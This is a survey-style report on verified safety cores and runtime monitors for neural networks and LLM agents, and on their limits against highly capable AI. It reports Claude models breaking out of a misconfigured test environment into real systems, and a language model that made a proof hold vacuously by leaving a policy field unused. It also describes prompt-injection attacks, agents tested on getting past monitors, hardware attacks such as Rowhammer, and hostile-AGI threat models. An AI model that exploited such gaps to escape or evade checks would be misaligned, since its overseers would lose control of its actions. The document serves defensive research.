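| Its actions don't depend on a secret | Only if the network never receives the secret | Only if the network never receives the secret, or under a stricter rule that also blocks harmless actions | A solver can compare the program's actions for different secrets |
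| It performs at least as well as a stated minimum | Mostly a matter for tests | Mostly a matter for tests | Provable in principle, but the minimum may be lower than what the network achieves |
| It obeys a safety rule that someone adds later | Needs new tests and perhaps retraining | A new core can enforce the rule, perhaps with many interventions | A solver can check the same program, which may need repair |
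| It has no hidden trigger | No general method | No, but a trigger can't cause a forbidden state | A solver can search the program, but not the network that processes its images |
| Engineers can trace the reason for each action | No | Only for interventions | Yes, although the chain of tests may be long |

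## Does the design work for AI agents that act through software?

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools, which can let it read files, send emails, change bookings or run commands on a computer. The hybrid design applies to agents with few changes. The language model is the unverified network, each tool call or command is an action, and the checked core sits between the model and its tools.

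Part of the core's job is easier in software. A robot's core has to predict the effect of a command with an imperfect model of the physical world, while a software agent's core can look up the exact status of an order in a shop's database. There can also be more time for checks, since a payment can wait half a second, unlike a steering command. However, the specification is harder to write. For example, whether an agent may send an email depends on who asked for it, what it contains and where that information came from.

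The best-studied threat is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. For example, an agent summarising a supplier's document might follow a planted instruction to forward confidential files. As in the Simplex proof, the core does not depend on any assumption about why the model proposes an action, so it handles an action caused by an injected instruction like any other mistake.

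The usual fallback is to refuse the action. This leaves the outside world unchanged, and the agent can read the refusal and try something else. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested this on simulated missions, such as evacuating casualties, in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026). The planner reached a forbidden state in most missions without the core and in none with it. Four in five of the episodes with a refusal still ended in an acceptable outcome. But refusing can cause harm. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the core then refuses the new booking, the customer has no flight.

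### A proof that ignores the model

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a property of an agent framework, the ordinary software that receives the model's requests and carries them out. The proof has five steps:

1. List every kind of action that the model can request, each in a fixed format.
2. Represent the model as a procedure with no content. The verifier then has to allow for any action on the list, in any order.
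3. Write a policy that says which outside effects the framework may produce in which situations.
4. Describe a simplified version of the framework, and prove that it obeys the policy for every sequence of requests.
5. Prove that each step of the detailed version matches a step of the simplified one. A refused request counts as a step with no effect.

It follows by induction that the framework produces only permitted effects, whatever the model requests.

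The method has been applied to PocketFlow, a very small framework, with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. If the model requests a file outside the folder, the framework doesn't open it. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the verification tool Dafny then checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

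The guarantee holds for a deployed agent only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the checked interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a case where the assumed boundary did not exist. A configuration mistake had connected test systems to the internet, and Claude models broke into real systems outside the test.

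Effect exclusivity is one part of the trusted base. The others are:

- the policy;
- the definitions that link the simplified framework to the detailed one;
- the code that converts the model's text into an action on the list and passes it to the core;
- Dafny's verifier, and its compiler, which translates the verified program into Python.

The proof also leaves out timing, simultaneous operations, the operating system and the hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if something fails at these lower levels.

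The proof does not cover the meaning of what the model writes, so it does not guarantee truthfulness or rule out deception and manipulation. For example, if the policy lets an agent email customers, the agent can send them false information.

A valid proof can also fail to cover what the agent does. In one experiment, the policy template had no field for an effect that the agent could produce. A language model with access to the framework's source code left the nearest field unused, so the rule about that field was true only because the field was always empty. The proof passed Dafny's verification and three extra checks designed to catch bad specifications, although nothing was monitoring the effect. Moon and Varshney conclude that the method needs a further check for such cases.

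The guarantee is stronger when the framework offers only narrow actions. A framework can enforce a precise rule on "read a file in this folder" but very little on "run any command", because a single command can do almost anything. Coding agents need to run commands, so a core for them must determine what each command does.

### The same command, allowed once and then refused

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a core for agents that run arbitrary commands. In their example, a company has a sensitive inventory file. The agent may read it for local checks, and may upload harmless status reports to an outside website, but the inventory must not leave the company. The agent proposes three commands:

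| Command | Label of the report beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Public | Allowed, and the report becomes sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refused |

The first and third commands are identical, so a filter that checked only the command's text would have to treat them the same way. Tether can distinguish them because it keeps a label for each file and passes that label along with the data through any number of intermediate files.

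To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a temporary copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back any outgoing network traffic. It translates the record into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload" and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both. This is a practical version of the monitors that Ligatti and colleagues studied.

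The record doesn't always show where data went, so when data might have moved, Tether treats it as if it did. If a program reads one file and later writes to another, Tether gives the second file the first one's label, even if the program copied nothing.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and proved seven properties of it for action sequences of any length. Two of these are that secret data never leaves the local network and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. These proofs are about the simple actions, so Tether's trusted base includes the translation from operating-system records to actions, the operating system itself, the recording software, the network proxy and Lean. The researchers tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an agent instructed to get past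 the monitor. They fixed the faults the tests revealed, and the agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions.

They then replayed recorded runs from two collections of realistic programming and system-administration tasks:

| Collection | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

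Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to review commands before they are executed, did worse on the same runs. It blocked 91.6 per cent of the attacks and 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave it the written policy, it wrongly blocked only 3.5 per cent of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether's combined 4.7 per cent, but it missed about one attack in nine.

Tether's perfect score covers only runs made up entirely of actions it can record and interpret. The tests excluded runs that used background processes or databases, though a stricter policy could block such operations. They also excluded attacks that are harmful only because of their meaning, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs can't be judged without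 understanding the content, and no formal monitor can handle those runs.

The false-alarm rates could well be higher on new tasks, because the researchers had refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much. Even at the measured rates, if one run in 1,000 contained an attack, Tether would wrongly block about 47 runs for each attack it stopped. Some of these blocks might be welcome, though, because in 50 of the 74 wrongly blocked runs, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to.

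### Proved policies and written rules

Many systems check an agent's actions against formal rules, but they differ in what has been proved. The program that applies the rules may contain errors, and the rules may fail to achieve what their author intended. Tether has proofs about both the program and the rules.

The proof in *LEANGUARD* covers only how the core applies the rules. The core allows a tool call if at least one permit covers it, every requirement is met, no prohibition applies and no check ends in an error. The proof shows that every allowed call satisfies the rules, as defined separately in temporal logic. In a shop, for example, one rule requires the customer to have confirmed the exact exchange. The core checks trusted records for the confirmation, so model output stating that the customer agreed isn't enough to satisfy the rule. A language model drafted the 45 rules for the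 customer-service tests from written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them.

*Agenra* (2026) describes a similar core with proofs in Lean. The core checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but it cannot check whether the person who gave the approval judged correctly.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that enforces written rules without proving anything about the policy. FORGE records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. A typical rule blocks an email if it goes to an outsider and depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. The rules are written in Datalog, so checking them always produces a verdict. Enforcement is guaranteed only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and its records are accurate.

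*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) computes a shield from a manual written for people, using a game like those in shield synthesis. One manual for business travel requires the agent to check the distance before booking, and forbids flights of less than 500 kilometres. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield blocks the booking and suggests the check. It also blocks the agent from declaring the task finished while a booking is outstanding. However, it can't make the agent book anything, and it stops enforcing the requirement after a set number of calls. A language model translates the manual into logic, with no guarantee that the translation is right, and another interprets any free text while the agent works.

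CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model plans from the user's request, while the other reads untrusted data but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the policy before every tool call. An injected instruction can therefore affect the data the plan uses but shouldn't be able to change the plan.

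In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is complete, and they found gaps at the edges of what it tracks. Their alternative is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean that secret inputs can't influence public outputs, except possibly through whether the program finishes. This holds for every program in the language, including programs the model writes while it is running. The drawback, as with the hospital robot's fixed route, is that the language also blocks some harmless programs.

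| System | What has a machine-checked proof | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow with containment verification | The framework produces only permitted effects | The policy, and the code between the model and the core |
| Tether | The rule engine's main properties and seven properties of the policy | The translation from operating-system records to actions |
| LeanGuard | The core allows only calls that satisfy the rules | The rules, and the facts supplied to the core |
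| LLMbda | Secret inputs don't influence public outputs | The labels that people give to data, and any exceptions they allow |
| CaMeL | Nothing | The interpreter and the policies |
| FORGE | Nothing | The rules, the interception of actions and the records |
| MENTOR | Nothing, though a standard method computes the shield | The translation of the manual and the interpretation of text |

### What the checks cost in completed tasks

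No distilled language model exists for comparison, so researchers can measure how much a core reduces performance only by testing the same agent with and without one. The results vary widely, and some agents complete more tasks with a core. AgentDojo and DTap test agents on everyday work while planting or issuing malicious instructions. τ²-bench simulates customer service in which the agent must follow a company's rules.

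| Core | Test | Tasks completed without the core | Tasks completed with the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, rules about each action | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| FORGE | τ²-bench, airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE | τ²-bench, retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| LeanGuard, refusals with an explanation | τ²-bench | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, refusals without an explanation | τ²-bench | 72.7% | 68.9% |
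| LeanGuard, read-only permissions | DTap | 53.1% | 12.5% |

On AgentDojo, both sets of FORGE rules cut successful attacks from 14.1 per cent to below 1 per cent. The strict rules forbid any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, which rules out ordinary jobs such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. Under the other set, whether an action is allowed depends on whether the user requested it and where its details came from. Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under this second set as under the strict rules, with almost the same security. Much of the loss in completed tasks therefore comes from crude rules rather than from having a core.

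The customer-service results are better because breaking the company's rules usually means failing the task. A refusal that gives a reason lets the agent correct its mistake. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. The success rate in those 33 combinations rose by 31 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. One of the three models still did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE.

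LeanGuard's large loss on DTap is mostly because the agents were allowed to read records but not to change anything, so they couldn't complete tasks that required a change. In the telecom tasks, which needed no changes, the success rate stayed the same. This deployment also cut direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the assistant completed only one task in eight, too few to be of much use to a company.

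Explaining refusals helped four of the five models on τ²-bench, though the largest model did better with refusals alone. *LEANGUARD* also describes a tool that looks for a call similar to the refused one and proves that the rules permit it. The tool found one for 88 of 252 calls that the core had refused because of their details, usually within a few milliseconds. It has been tested on recorded refusals but not yet connected to a working agent.

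Advice on what to do next can help even more. Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. On a set of banking tasks, MENTOR, which gives such advice, raised this share from 0 to 76 per cent for Llama 3.1, a fairly weak model, and from 82 to 90 per cent for Qwen3.6. Systems that only blocked calls did less well, often because agents repeated the blocked call.

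Turning on CaMeL's guarantee seems to greatly reduce the number of tasks it completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* described its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but in later tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL completed half as many AgentDojo banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

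In a test on the whole of AgentDojo reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. CaMeL has difficulty with ordinary tasks partly because its planning model writes the program before any tool has returned results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the planner needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance. Developers can meet this requirement by adding the formats to the tool descriptions once.

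A core can also reduce performance without improving security. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent, which enforces rules about tool permissions, for agents that run shell commands. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models measured. These results apply only to the adapted versions, but they suggest that a core designed for clearly defined tools may not work well for an agent that uses a command line.

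Computing time matters less here than it did for small control networks. FORGE typically decides in less than a millisecond, and the agent takes longer mainly because it has to retry after a refusal. On AgentDojo, the average run took 7.7 seconds with FORGE's less strict rules and 5.9 seconds without them.

### Whether the benchmarks can test such rules

AgentDojo may overstate how much a good core would reduce an agent's usefulness, because each user gives one instruction at the start and can't respond after that. In real use, a core could ask the user to confirm an unusual payment, but on AgentDojo it can only allow or refuse it.

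In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless one at a time. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8 per cent of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo runs. They consider the rules good enough to select cases for human review, but not to block actions automatically. They didn't run any agents, so the false alarms are only a rough guide to how many tasks would fail if the rules blocked actions.

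The rules did badly partly because the recordings lacked information the rules depend on. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the rule "a payment needs an earlier approval" flagged every payment, and a list of keywords would have done just as well. Neither collection records times, so rules such as "consent expires after 24 hours" can't be tested.

More specific rules did better where the data allowed them. On the banking tasks, flagging only payments to people who didn't appear in earlier account records reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79 to 70 per cent. Such a rule depends on accurate records, and attackers can write some of the text that an agent reads. The researchers therefore recommend trusting a payee's details only if the agent looked them up itself.

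In 52.5 per cent of the 1,980 recorded conversations in τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show whether rules about approval would stop them. Kekatos and colleagues propose combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks and recording twelve details of every event, including the time, the approval and the source of the data.

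## Would a small checked core hold against systems more capable than people?

A proof that holds even if the network outputs random numbers should also hold for a network much more intelligent than its designers. Checked cores therefore appeal to people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work, and about the systems that might follow it. Critics mostly doubt that the specification and the environment model would be good enough, but few dispute the logic of the proofs.

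### The argument that capability doesn't matter

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Their case for relying on proof has three parts:

1. A proof about the core covers every action that the network could output, including the cleverest one, so it doesn't weaken as the network becomes more capable.
2. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is cheap. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code written by people are enough.
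3. People can therefore require an AI system to prove that each action it proposes is safe, and have a trusted checker refuse any action without a valid proof. Nobody has to trust or understand the system that wrote the proof.

A small checked core can block every forbidden action, but a very capable system may still be able to do great harm with permitted ones. In the same way, a chess arbiter who knows only the rules can stop a world champion from making illegal moves but not from winning.

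The second premise is the most secure of the three. Still, proof tools may not withstand an opponent looking for their errors, as the title of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* indicates. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the checker small and running a second, independent one. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest training the proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it act only through a theorem prover. The AI would then know little about the outside world and have no direct way to affect it.

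### What the proof should be about

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI systems to run as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They expect these systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They rely instead on full distillation, which they believe does not reduce performance.

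The same paper proposes a kind of checked core called a provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks an action against formal rules before the action happens. It could be a lock that opens only for the correct key, or an aircraft that blocks commands to fly into buildings. A "meta-contract" would control changes to the rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They want a separate safeguard at each stage, so that the design software would not produce the virus, the DNA synthesiser would not make it and the drones would not fly. The last two safeguards would work even if the group's AI had none of its own. But the group could get round them with an older synthesiser and ordinary drones, so the plan depends on nearly everyone using the protected machines.

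Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards under which powerful hardware would run only software that proves its own compliance. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark goes further and argues that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell a medicine without them.

Guaranteed Safe AI, the approach described by Dalrymple and colleagues, lets developers keep the network. It needs a model of the environment (a "world model"), a specification and a verifier. If the verifier shows that the AI's output satisfies the specification under the world model, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the AI.

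They also argue that a readable model of the environment may be easier to build than a readable version of the system that acts in it, which distillation would require. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and the axioms of geometry are much simpler than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. This is a good argument for the hybrid in areas with known rules, but a weaker one for politics or the economy, where nobody has comparable rules. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the answer may differ between areas.

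They grade models and specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | Environment model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | People's intuitive judgements |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect |
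| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes in parts and people audit |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety |
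| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in every situation |

The verifier has its own scale, which runs from no guarantee at level 0, through various kinds of testing, to a proven limit on the probability of failure at level 9 and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

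Most of the cores built so far enforce specifications at level 3, such as "don't hit anything" or "don't open files outside this folder". Level 5 for the environment model is possible only for rules about the AI's own outputs. Moon and Varshney's proof about an agent framework comes close to level 5 because it covers only which requests the framework carries out, not their consequences. A rule against harming people is about consequences, so enforcing it requires a model of how they come about.

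A single system can combine models from several levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it. A guarantee that depends on both is only as good as the looser model.

### Defining harm

Because harm is hard to define, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes is harmful. But verifying this would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

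Another option is to use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies harm. But by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, if the specification for a hospital's AI limits the number of recorded complications, the AI could comply by getting staff to record fewer of them. A weak system might never find this solution. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the specification may have to be very accurate for a system that is good at planning. The proof still holds as the network becomes more capable, but a specification that was good enough for a weaker network may no longer be.

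They suggest several ways to make the problem easier:

- Engineers can write cautious rules that guarantee safety but also forbid many harmless actions.
- They can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. "The car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to formalise than "the camera software recognises every pedestrian".
- AI can propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two of them disagree.
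- A specification can be something that a system satisfies completely, unlike a reward that can always be higher, so the system gains nothing by pursuing it further.

The last point helps only with the specification itself. A system that is also trying to do a task well still benefits from any permitted shortcut, including harmful ones that the specification doesn't mention.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that these difficulties rule out strong guarantees against most of the serious threats from AI, at least in the near term. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an AI that screens DNA orders and verifies that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson objects that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life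 of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro replied that a DNA synthesiser doesn't need to predict anything. It could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority that has judged it safe. The machine would then only have to check the signature, which it can do exactly, rather than work out whether the sequence is harmless. This would stop someone from simply ordering smallpox, a real improvement on the machines Omohundro describes, which will make any sequence. But the authority would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would not show whether an AI had misled the authority.

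Some other threats have no such substitute. Dickson's example is a rule that a chatbot must not produce misinformation. A user could post the answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer can't know whose beliefs to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

### Modelling the world

Dickson also objects more generally that a proof applies to a system of symbols, while the threats come from the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the landing computer of the Mars rover Perseverance, but they proved only that the software's design was correct, not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one estimate software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

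A model also needs data about the starting conditions. Dickson mentions a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, that took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). No exact model of even one person is available, let alone one of a society.

Dalrymple and colleagues would model people as a range of possible behaviour, so exact predictions aren't needed. They also argue that the worst scenarios assume an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and no AI could do that if the world were too unpredictable to model. If AI can become that dangerous, they reason, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

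This reply is only partly convincing because an attacker needs to model only one weakness, while a defender needs to model all of them. An AI might be able to predict the results of one plan even if nobody could model the results of every plan it could choose. Its predictions might also exist only inside a neural network, in a form that no person could audit.

Another reply to Dickson was that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require certainty, because a specification can set a maximum probability of harm. Dickson answered that even a small probability is too high when someone is trying to cause the failure. If a DNA synthesiser wrongly accepts a dangerous order 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. The specification would have to set an extremely low limit, and the model would have to be accurate enough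 to justify it.

More capable AI could help build the models. Dickson expected it to help with proofs but much less with modelling and specification, and thought major help might come only from superintelligence, which would be too late. Since then, language models have written both the specifications and the proofs for Moon and Varshney's small agent framework. That is more progress on specifications than Dickson seems to have expected, but still far from a usable model of society.

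Some supporters of formal methods share part of this scepticism. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one of several approaches, but says that many papers claim far too much for it.

### Systems that look for gaps

A model that is wrong only in rare situations can still be dangerous if the system has a reason to seek those situations out. Suppose a warehouse model is correct except for one floor tile in a million, where a robot would slip through a barrier. A robot that stepped on tiles at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of hitting the bad tile in 10,000 steps. A robot that earned more reward beyond the barrier, and could plan well enough to find the tile, would go straight to it, so an error rate measured with the first robot would be of little use in predicting how the second would behave.

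The Rowhammer attack exploits a gap between the usual model of a computer and its physical memory. A program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring cells. The model doesn't include this effect, so a monitor based on the model would allow every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

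Omohundro sees Rowhammer as a reason to extend proofs down to the electronics. His plan with Tegmark also includes hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. These measures would make attacks harder, but each deeper model still depends on assumptions about the level beneath it.

In the discussion following Dickson's post, Omohundro pointed out that engineers build bridges that last for decades or longer by following established models and rules. An AI could therefore design a bridge and prove that the design follows the same rules. A critic replied that the rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could satisfy every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out.

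Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. The proposed remedy is to define a class of adversaries and prove that nothing they can do would break the system. Such a proof gives a much stronger guarantee than compliance with a design code, but it covers only the attacks that the definition includes. A system more capable than its designers is more likely to find an attack they left out.

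Engineers can make a core more likely to hold by keeping the protected system simple. Omohundro stresses that they don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to make proof possible. A gate that compares a digital signature with a list has far fewer places for an unexpected attack than a core that has to judge the economic consequences of a policy.

Even a perfect proof applies only to a machine that matches the one it describes. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that their synthesiser matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing faults or backdoors. Users of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections. Tamper-detecting hardware could reduce the need for inspections after manufacture, but someone would still have to establish that the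 factory had built the hardware correctly.

### When refusal is dangerous

Nobody can safely switch off a moving car's controller, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system, like the fallback controller in the Simplex architecture.

The same problem could arise on a much larger scale. Suppose an AI has balanced a country's electricity supply for ten years, and the grid company has closed its old control rooms. If the core rejects the AI's commands, supply and demand soon stop matching and the power fails. To prevent this, the grid would need a verified fallback controller that can run it at least at a basic level. As people come to rely on the AI for more services, the fallback has to become more capable, which makes it harder to verify.

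If each refusal causes a blackout, dependence on the system also gives the people who control the core a strong reason to relax its rules or switch it off. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts could make hasty changes harder, but they would also delay fixing a bad rule.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period. If nobody can verify it again by the end, operations stop or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods also make the proof easier, because it has to cover less of the future. The grid would need a safe mode that still works, such as a control room with trained staff who practise regularly. Maintaining it would cost money every year, even if nobody ever needed it.

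### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, is running the largest attempt to test these ideas. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years for an AI "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. The aim was to give AI the kind of safety assurances people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

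The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* by Dalrymple (2024), describes a gatekeeper much larger than the monitors and shields used in robots. It would have three AI components, all based on leading general-purpose models. The first would help experts build a mathematical model of the task and write the specification. The second would search for proofs that the probability of harm is below a limit, and a small verified program would check them. The third would retrain a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify, so the network in use would be at least partly verified.

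Dalrymple wanted to disprove three sceptical claims, and ARIA has since changed how it pursues two of them.

| Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can build models and specifications | Expanded the work |
| AI that provably meets a specification can't compete economically | A trained controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety limits and outperforms uncertified ones | Cancelled this part and moved its £18 million to the tools |
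| Nobody would use such a system | A real organisation running one in a critical setting, such as a power grid | Moved the focus to cybersecurity |

The demonstrations were meant to influence governments and companies. Dalrymple argued that they might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. They would have to believe that the approach could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years, while delivering more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's potential value in the meantime.

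ARIA changed course in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading models had improved faster than expected, so many of the skills the programme had planned to fund seemed likely to appear in general-purpose models anyway. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the teams applying for the machine-learning work.

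A second reason matters more for the future of gatekeepers. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that runs behind it, and anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without a gatekeeper. The current plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

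None of these reasons shows that a gatekeeper wouldn't work. But ARIA also cancelled the work meant to show whether AI with proven safety limits could outperform uncertified systems, so the programme won't settle that question as planned.

The new aim is to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce software, hardware designs and models that come with proofs. ARIA has started with cybersecurity and is funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data that once went through dedicated wires. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers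 on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

Much of this work verifies the things an AI might attack instead of the AI itself. Omohundro described a similar aim in the discussion of Dickson's post, which was to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. This approach doesn't require the owner of a dangerous AI to cooperate, which is useful when people can download models. It also needs less ambitious specifications, since "nobody can log in without the right key" is much easier to formalise than "the AI does no harm". But it protects only what people have rebuilt. One participant objected that a hostile AGI could build its own facilities somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

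ARIA still sees a possible use for the hybrid design in physical systems. Ammann's list of possible later applications includes a system with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, which engineers would certify as a whole.

Ammann also leaves open how far the programme depends on AI being trustworthy, and whether it should assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A finished core doesn't need this assumption about the network it guards, but the people building the core might need it if they rely on AI to help write the environment model and the specification. The proof checker would not detect a danger that such an AI had left out of the model. People have to find these omissions, and Ammann wants new tools that would help by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases.
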